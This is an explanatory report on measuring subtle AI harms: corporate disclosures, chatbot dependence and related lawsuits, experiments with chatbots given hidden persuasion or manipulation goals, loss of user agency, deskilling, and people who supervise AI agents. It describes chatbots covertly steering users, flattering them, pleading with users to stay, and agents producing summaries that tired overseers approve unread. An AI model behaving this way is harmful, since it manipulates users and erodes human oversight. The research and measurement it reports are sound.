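The largest companies acknowledge discrimination about ten times as often as loss of agency, although the experts considered severe harm from the two about equally likely. This is better support for the claim of neglect relative to bias than the counts of federal documents gave. It doesn't support the same claim about job loss, which only three of the 100 companies acknowledge and which the experts considered more dangerous. (As noted earlier, the experts' severity scale may understate loss of agency.)

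The 4% is only four companies, all in the information sector, and the standard for counting a company was low. IBM clearly qualifies because it wrote that AI agents could affect people's "ability to engage in critical thinking, make choices and act independently". Salesforce qualifies partly because it noted that its AI might send emails that a sales manager had not reviewed, which sounds more like a lapse in supervision than a loss of the ability to decide. None of the 21 finance and insurance companies acknowledged loss of agency, although the experts rated that sector "extremely vulnerable" to it.

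Saeri and colleagues sampled only publicly listed companies, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots matter a great deal for questions about dependence. Human coders also agreed only moderately on which passages acknowledged a risk. But a reviewer checked every final decision, and coding errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap of 41 to 4.

Developers can also disclose an AI model's risks in its model card, a document published with the model that describes what it does and where it may fail. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined 461,181 model cards taken in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the site's default text in place.

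The sections with real content contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 44% of these mentions, and overreliance and loss of agency together for 0.6%, or roughly 220. These last two risks together made up 2% of incidents in the AI Incident Database and 7% of the risks in an early version of the MIT list. Developers therefore gave them less attention than journalists or researchers did.

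Part of the reason is probably that developers write these cards before releasing a model. At that point they can test whether it describes men and women differently, but they can't observe whether people grow dependent on it until people have used it for some time. Rao and colleagues also found that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, so the percentages depend heavily on a few widely copied cards. And the data predate much of the public concern about dependence on chatbots.

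### What silence may mean

The most direct objection to the securities study is that filings exist to inform investors, so a company has no reason to include a harm that poses no financial risk to it. Allmendinger and colleagues accept that leaving out such a harm need not break any law, but they argue that the omission still matters because the public has few other sources. Laws that require companies to report AI incidents, discussed later, often have them report to regulators, without creating a public record. And if filings were never meant to cover harms to society, nobody can cite a filing that mentions none as evidence that a product is harmless.

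A company may also stay silent because the risk is small relative to its size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. In one of Amazon's incidents, in 2018, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The resulting costs were probably too small to affect an investor's decision to buy Amazon shares.

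This reply seems right, but it is awkward for diffuse harms, because a larger company's products can slightly affect more people, while a harm has to be larger before it matters to the company's investors. A start-up might have to disclose a lawsuit over its companion app that a company of Alphabet's size could leave out.

Disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that a company faces an unusual risk. Earlier research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' warnings about cyberattacks used to be associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began disclosing the risk whatever their exposure. If the same happens with AI, outsiders will learn about as little from a company's disclosure of a risk as from its failure to mention one.

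When a company had built the AI system involved in an incident, it had disclosed that type of risk in advance 58% of the time, compared with 24% when it had only deployed someone else's system. Deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. They may also not understand the system well, since a provider can change it without telling them. Some deployers therefore probably don't disclose a risk because they don't know about it, even though they often see the people affected.

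Some developers publish data that make their products look bad. Microsoft reported that one of its models inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, and that a safety instruction reduced the rate to 0.4%. Google DeepMind published the rates at which Gemini used manipulative tactics, and OpenAI published its estimate of emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Anthropic has studied its users' conversations for signs of lost agency, as a later section describes.

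Without these publications, outsiders would know much less about subtle harms. But each company chose the question, the definition and the date of publication, and it can stop publishing whenever the results become inconvenient. The publications show that at least some companies can measure these harms, but outsiders can't tell from them what else those companies have measured and not published.

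### How emotional dependence on chatbots came into view

Emotional dependence started out as a typical subtle harm. It develops slowly and in private, and the person affected may enjoy it. But within about two years it became a subject of lawsuits and legislation, mainly because some cases ended in death.

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Her complaint quoted his conversations with one of the platform's characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Their complaint quoted at length from months of ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone, and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content.

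The conversations mattered because the families could get them without the company's help. In most of the cases discussed so far, the company has the evidence and outsiders have to guess. With a chatbot, the user also has a copy, so a parent or a journalist can read exactly what it wrote. Two months after the California suit, OpenAI published its figures on suicidal planning and emotional attachment, which gave reporters and legislators an estimate of how common these problems were, in addition to the individual stories.

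News coverage changed the incident record too. Booth reports that incidents involving human-computer interaction, including cases of users developing delusions while talking to chatbots, rose in 2025. Reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in the same year. This change is evidence against the claim that databases always capture bias better than subtler harms.

It is not good evidence that dependence became more common or discrimination rarer, however. The classification comes from a language-model tool that its developers have yet to validate fully. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. The lawsuits surely contributed to that scrutiny, so one well-documented death can lead to many more reports of similar cases. (The earlier self-harm estimate suggests that bad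 responses did increase in 2025, but because more people were using chatbots.)

State legislatures acted faster than usual. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 with similar requirements and extra protections for minors. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

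From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will create an official record that doesn't depend on journalists, but it will cover crises, so a user who has stopped seeing friends and never mentions suicide won't appear in it.

State governments have also gone to court. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character AI, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled the public about the safety of its chatbots. Several more families have sued OpenAI since the California case. The company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025.

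These lawsuits contain allegations, only some of which are easy to check. An authentic transcript can establish what a chatbot wrote, provided the complaint hasn't left out important context, but it can't establish that the person would have survived if they hadn't used the chatbot. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the California case and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed the teenager to seek help.

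In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims in the Florida case against Character AI to go ahead, which meant only that they could succeed if the alleged facts were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested whether the chatbot had caused the death. A victory for Kentucky in its own suit might not settle such questions either, because a court can find that a company misled consumers without deciding what caused any particular death. A victory also would not show how many users are dependent.

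This harm became visible because there was an identifiable victim, a dated event, a verbatim record outside the company's control and a family with a legal claim. Ordinary dependence still lacks most of these. The man whose companion app keeps him up after he says goodnight has a transcript, but lawyers and reporters are unlikely to take up a case of lost sleep.

Other subtle harms leave even less evidence. A voter whose opinions shift slightly over months of chatting may have a complete record of the conversations and still be unable to tell which opinions the chatbot changed. A doctor has no record of her attention fading, and her patients don't know they have anything to complain about. If AI makes two nuclear powers quicker to misread each other, the evidence will be in classified systems on both sides, and private plaintiffs are unlikely to get it.

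## Measuring manipulation

Researchers can study manipulation through experiments, but the results depend heavily on the design. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). After eight weeks, support for a $1,500 monthly payment had moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. For another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved support by 21 points.

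A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that chatbots hardly influence anyone or that they are alarmingly persuasive, depending on which figure it was. To interpret either one, we need to know what the researchers measured, what they compared it with, how much persuasion people were exposed to, and how soon afterwards the researchers checked for an effect.

### Belief, behaviour, awareness and harm

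A change of opinion is the easiest outcome to measure. Participants rate their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a chatbot. But people also change their minds when they hear a good argument, so finding one is not in itself evidence of manipulation. A change of opinion also may not affect what people do.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to receive after the study. They had secretly labelled a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing without steering would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Of the people who used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. This rose to 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and to 61.2% when the researchers told the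 chatbot to promote them.

Only 22.3% of the people in that last group said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim from another group, 14.6% said they had noticed bias. Hiding the aim also made the chatbot less effective, though 40.7% of this group still chose a sponsored book.

Asking people whether they noticed manipulation may itself make them suspicious. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for unprompted remarks about hidden motives in participants' feedback. Between 13% and 29% of participants made such remarks when a chatbot had been steering their purchases, compared with 8% to 10% when it had been steering how they handled emotional problems.

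It is harder to establish whether the influence left people worse off. Sabour and colleagues dealt with this by writing scenarios that each had four options, one that suited the person described and three that would harm them. Their 233 participants imagined, for example, that they were buying a fitness tracker or had fallen out with a close friend. They rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had information about the participant's personality and a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option.

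In the emotional scenarios, 42.3% of decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the manipulative chatbot. The figure was 41.5% for a third version that also had a list of established psychological tactics, so a hidden goal was apparently enough to shift decisions even without the list. The choices were hypothetical, however, and people may be more careful with their own money and friendships.

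Salvi and colleagues let people judge their own choices, so the researchers didn't have to decide what was good for them. They offered each participant $1 in place of the book, revealed which books were sponsored, and then made the offer again. Before the disclosure, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. Afterwards, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, and by 1 point in the search group. So in the groups with a promoting chatbot, roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. The drop was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels all along, so it can't simply be a reaction to discovering hidden sponsorship.

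### The comparison group

In the emotional scenarios, 12.8% of decisions moved to a harmful option even after a conversation with the helpful version of the chatbot, so the hidden goal accounts for about 30 percentage points of the 42.3%.

The effect on purchases is less clear because the paper reports two figures for the helpful chatbot, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results. The paper's effect sizes fit 28.3%, which would make the effect of the hidden goal about 33 percentage points, compared with 26.5 using the abstract's figures.

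Researchers can also compare a chatbot with another source of information. In the Google DeepMind experiments described earlier, Akbulut and colleagues gave the comparison group cards with one-sided information. On investment decisions, the chatbot did better than the cards on most measures. On health supplements, a chatbot with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned towards. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Part of the difference between health and finance may therefore come from the cards.

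*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

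They also tested real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat on an unrelated subject. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by less than 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote: 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached with examples of what the AI would have written.

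These results are good evidence that AI could replace skilled human persuaders in text conversations. They are less useful for estimating how much AI would add to the influence people already experience, because few people regularly argue with expert debaters. Political advertising is a more realistic comparison for most voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

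### Dose and follow-up

Most of these experiments involve one conversation and measure its effect within minutes. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people whose opinions they had tried to change 5 to 10 months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

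Shorter follow-ups can therefore mislead. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) bases its claim of lasting change on 47 people resurveyed after about two weeks. That is long enough to rule out an effect that disappears overnight, but many opinions could still revert in the following months.

Repeated conversations might have a larger effect than a single one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a useful design for testing this with chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. The researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none, and the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. Researchers can compare the flattering and neutral groups to separate the effect of flattery from the effect of talking regularly to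 any chatbot.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest to ordinary use. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot before changing anything. The researchers then secretly instructed it to add a sentence or two about basic income when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs or taxes, at most once per conversation.

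Few conversations were on topics where basic income could easily come up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers began showing all participants an economic news story and suggested topics about money. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention. On average, basic income came up in about 2 of each person's 65 conversations.

Rarity explains only part of the small effect. The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only these additional people, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, about five times as large. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation on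 basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many people in the other group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14. For openings within a week of the survey, it was about 0.09. This fits with an effect that fades, but the evidence is weak because people who discuss money just before a survey may differ from the rest.

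Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden arguments had so little effect. The comparison of 21 points with 1 is therefore partly between an effect measured soon after persuasion and one measured later. If open persuasion fades as quickly as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the gap could be much smaller after several months.

The 1-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On the more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was only just statistically significant.

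People noticed the hidden arguments to some extent. Asked on a five-point scale how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them, they rated it 0.13 points higher than the comparison group did, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that stronger persuasion would be easier to detect and would drive users away. They may be right, but people in their experiment did not trust the chatbot less or use it measurably less.

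### Which studies measure manipulation

Persuasion and manipulation can both change someone's mind, so a study of manipulation also needs evidence that the chatbot bypassed or exploited the person's judgment.

| Study | What the chatbot did | What the result mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a position, mostly with factual claims | Persuasion |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden arguments | Added short arguments to conversations on other subjects | Covert persuasion |
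| Salvi and colleagues | Promoted randomly chosen books as if giving impartial advice | Covert steering, probably manipulation |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Pursued a hidden goal, with or without instructions to manipulate | Manipulative attempts, and the combined effect of persuasion and manipulation |
| Sabour and colleagues | Steered people towards options that would harm them | Manipulation in hypothetical choices |
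| De Freitas and colleagues | Used emotional appeals when people said goodbye | Manipulation of behaviour |

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the facts in their conversations and found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Some of what looks like persuasion may therefore be unnoticed deception. True claims can also mislead by omission, as a researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes.

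Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether long, rapid replies might also work by leaving people too little time to think of objections, which would be closer to manipulation. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, but the share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for AI as for the human persuaders, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Counting a chatbot's manipulative tactics doesn't measure their influence, because some of them may backfire. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

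De Freitas and colleagues had a better standard for measuring manipulation than most, because a person who says goodbye has stated what they want. People in their experiment stayed for 16 seconds on average after the chatbot gave an ordinary farewell, but when it said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite to the software, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

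Even here, the wish to leave was partly artificial, because the researchers had required participants to chat for 15 minutes and then told them to choose a goodbye message from a list. Someone who has decided to go to bed may be harder to delay, or may be easier to delay if they are lonely.

### What the laboratory leaves out

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. Laboratory experiments nearly guarantee that people receive the message, because researchers pay them to read it. Velez and colleagues showed how much receiving the message matters in a separate test with similar instructions. When they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments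 about basic income.

Participants in laboratory studies also tend to hear only one side and answer questions immediately afterwards. A voter hears from rival campaigns, friends and the news before voting, and a shopper can read other reviews. These competing messages would usually weaken the effect of a single chatbot.

Trust may work in the opposite direction. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and volunteered more information about themselves over repeated sessions. Velez and colleagues' hidden arguments had nearly three times the effect on people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Their participants had used it for only about a month before the arguments began. Someone who has confided in a companion app every night for two years may trust it much more, and the app may have far more personal information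 to use.

Ethical limits also affect who takes part in experiments and what is at stake. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions to avoid distressing them. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, supplements and charities in their experiments. A careful researcher might also turn away someone like the recently divorced man whose companion app pleads with him at bedtime. These precautions are right, but they mean we can learn little from such experiments about serious harm to vulnerable people.

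Using simulated users avoids the ethical problem, but it can change how the chatbot behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often. Audits that rely on simulated users, such as the one in which De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 goodbyes to companion apps, may therefore not measure how often real users experience manipulation.

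### Evidence from elections

Researchers have run some experiments during real campaigns. Before the 2024 US election, they had voters talk for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, so these experiments measured open persuasion. The researchers asked about opinions and voting intentions, which can differ from how people vote.

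Such conversations are uncommon outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If someone had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each of the 80 had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰, or about a third. The true share of users who discuss elections is probably lower, because politically engaged people are likely to have most of these conversations. Velez and colleagues note that such people are also the hardest to persuade.

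Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Both can raise the subject themselves, so the shortage of openings that limited Velez and colleagues' chatbot would matter less, although many people would presumably ignore the messages.

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. We can learn little about subtle influence from this case because the behaviour was conspicuous enough to make the news. A chatbot that leaned slightly to one side only when users asked about politics would be much less likely to attract attention, so the absence of news stories about this kind of slant is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

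Media researchers tend to doubt that AI is deciding elections. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future and that a gradual loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert describe the evidence on AI's actual effects on democratic life as "limited and mixed" in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, their summary of a 2025 symposium at Oxford.

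The later experiment by Velez and colleagues supports the sceptics on covert persuasion by general-purpose chatbots. They chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they acknowledge that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. If a third of voters used such a chatbot and it moved 1% of them, the overall shift would be about a third of a percentage point. None of these experiments tested whether AI reduces trust in institutions, the danger that worries Simon most.

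### What a good study would need

A better study of covert influence would use a product that people already rely on and follow its users for many months. The researchers would pay participants to answer surveys but not to hold conversations, so that the number of opportunities for influence stayed realistic. They would record when each attempt at influence occurred and measure its effects at the same intervals in every group.

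The study would need at least three groups: one that received hidden influence, one that received the same influence with a clear label, and one that received none. Comparing the hidden and labelled groups would show how much of the effect depends on secrecy. In a similar comparison, Salvi and colleagues found that a label and a warning reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

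Participants would also state their own goals at the start, such as how much they want to spend or when they want to go to sleep. Researchers could then check whether the influence moved them away from those goals. At the end, the researchers would explain what had happened and let participants reconsider their choices.

An experiment that exposes vulnerable people to more manipulation would be unethical, but one that removes manipulation need not be. If a companion app already pleads with all its users, the company could run the split test described earlier by switching the pleading off for a random half of them. It could also ask both groups how well they sleep and whether they are glad they stayed. Outsiders can run a more limited test. Velez and colleagues recommend regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers start to lean in a new direction.

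## Measuring loss of human agency

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to text her ex-partner, sends its answer word for word, and asks for another when he replies. The chatbot has no hidden goal, and she may be pleased with the result. Whether she has lost any agency depends on what she would have written herself and whether she could still write it, and a chat log seldom shows either. Researchers therefore need different kinds of evidence to measure loss of agency in single decisions, in skills and in a society's control over its institutions.

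### Single decisions

The largest study of single decisions, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It classified 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

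Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might press them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they don't hold that view, which distorts a value judgment. Or the person might submit a public comment that the chatbot drafted and that misstates their position, which distorts an action.

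This definition concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, so it leaves out some losses of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, where the potential is always there because the doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes what the patient believes about their health. The patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their best interest.

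Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations that were unlikely to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as help with code. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest, from "none" to "severe". For example, when a user with common symptoms fears a rare disease, the rating for beliefs is "none" if Claude explains that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, but "severe" if it simply confirms the self-diagnosis. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as the user's regret over a message. Finally, it summarised and grouped the conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

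The rates below combine figures from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| What might be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

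The risk depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of loss of agency, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the number of cases by assuming a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which gives 76,000 a day, or about 532,000 a week. Counting only conversations with signs that a distorted belief had taken hold (0.048%) gives about 336,000 a week. One person could account for many of these conversations. The rates come from Claude, whose users do a lot of programming, and could well be higher for a chatbot that people use more for personal advice.

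The classification is less precise than these figures suggest. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who marked every conversation "mild" would pass it for all but the severe ones. If the model wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported figure for beliefs. The first filter, however, lowers the rates, since it discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

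Even a perfect classifier would not establish how many people were harmed. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion appeared in about 10% of those involving beliefs and about 2% of those involving actions. Some users had ended relationships over conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages Claude wrote for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true share is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot. But the remaining conversations must also include people who meant what their scripted messages said, and transcripts don't show which users will later regret sending theirs.

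### Trends and ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

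A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rise also occurred within the riskiest subjects. Its timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or fewer people may have reported ordinary failures as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of rated conversations. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that Claude was becoming worse for its users.

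Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether it concerned their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Approval fell below average when there were signs that they had acted on a distorted value judgment or sent something they regretted, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it.

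If people like the conversations that weaken their judgment, a company can't rely on satisfaction scores to find the problem, and complaints will miss many of the worst cases. Training a chatbot to win approval could also make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to draw disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and chose among them using a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much, so the model's scores did not favor such replies as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest.

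The ratings can also be read more charitably. Someone in distress may be grateful for a direct answer, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked them to answer the question themselves. People may also have a settled wish to defer, in which case it is less clear that anything has gone wrong.

### Skills after the AI is gone

Tests of people's unaided skill need a comparison, either with the same people before they used AI or with similar people who never had it.

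The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which covered 19 experienced doctors, is the best-known evidence from real work. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate, though some reports give it as "6%".

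*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how AI is changing human judgment, explains why the finding is contested. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though a real loss of skill would probably have lowered both. An earlier randomised trial found that this class of AI did not improve detection. The last point seems weaker than the others, since doctors could come to rely on a tool that doesn't help them.

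*Brainrot* (2026), which argues that people overlook deskilling as an AI risk, treats the same study as showing that exposure to AI harmed the doctors. It mentions that examinations were randomly assigned to use AI or not. But the drop was between unaided examinations in two different periods, and the random assignment doesn't rule out other changes in the clinics that could have contributed to it.

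Experiments that randomise access to AI avoid this problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of them with 1,222 people, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once they lost it, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up than people who had worked without it. This is good evidence that AI caused the difference, but the help was brief and the test followed immediately. The results may therefore reflect a temporary drop in effort after losing a convenient tool, rather than the fading of a skill over months.

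*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several other studies of learning. In high-school maths, pupils with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better on practice work than pupils who never had AI, but worse later without the chatbot. In a randomised experiment with only 52 participants, programmers who could use AI while working with an unfamiliar software library understood the library less well afterwards than those who could not. In a four-week study of people checking claims, AI helped while they were using it, but their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI declined over the weeks.

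The effect also depends on how AI is designed and used. In the maths study, the harm largely disappeared when the chatbot worked as a structured tutor. In a task about recommending exercises, people performed better on their own after AI had given them "contrastive" explanations, which compared its choice with the one a person would probably have made, than after ordinary explanations. In the programming study, patterns of use suggest that some ways of asking for help are better for learning than others.

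These results are encouraging, but they don't show that people became more skilled than they would have been without AI. The maths tutor mostly undid a loss, and the exercise study compared two kinds of AI explanation. *Brainrot* also describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants did better at data science tasks when they had AI, but showing that they had gained skill would require testing them without it.

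There is less evidence on writing. Some researchers have recorded less connectivity between brain areas in people who wrote essays with AI. But lower brain activity is unsurprising during an easier task, and it doesn't measure how well those people write alone.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people working with AI are often more capable than before. It finds limited field evidence that they become less capable without it, consisting of one contested study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings, and notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies suggests the opposite. That seems a fair summary for experienced professionals. The evidence of lost ability is stronger for people learning something new, because several randomised experiments found that AI which simply supplies answers leaves them worse at the task straight afterwards.

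### People who supervise AI

Loss of skill matters more when a person's job is to catch the software's mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can review them and keeps asking for approval, so people start approving without reading. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they also become less able to recognise a bad plan when they do read one.

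Training could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as successes and trains the next version on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

This position paper connects existing research without testing the whole chain. Some of the links have decent evidence, such as people's tendency to accept wrong suggestions from automated systems, but the training loop is a hypothesis. The paper also combines two problems that need different remedies, since a bored supervisor may recover after a break but one who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice.

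Mitchell and colleagues' most useful recommendations for measurement are two checks on people who supervise AI agents. An employer can plant errors in an agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches. It can also have supervisors regularly do the work themselves without AI. Suppose a supervisor catches 45 of 50 planted errors in January and 30 of 50 in July. If she can still do the work well without AI, she is probably paying less attention to the agent's output. If her unaided work has also declined, she has probably lost some of the skill.

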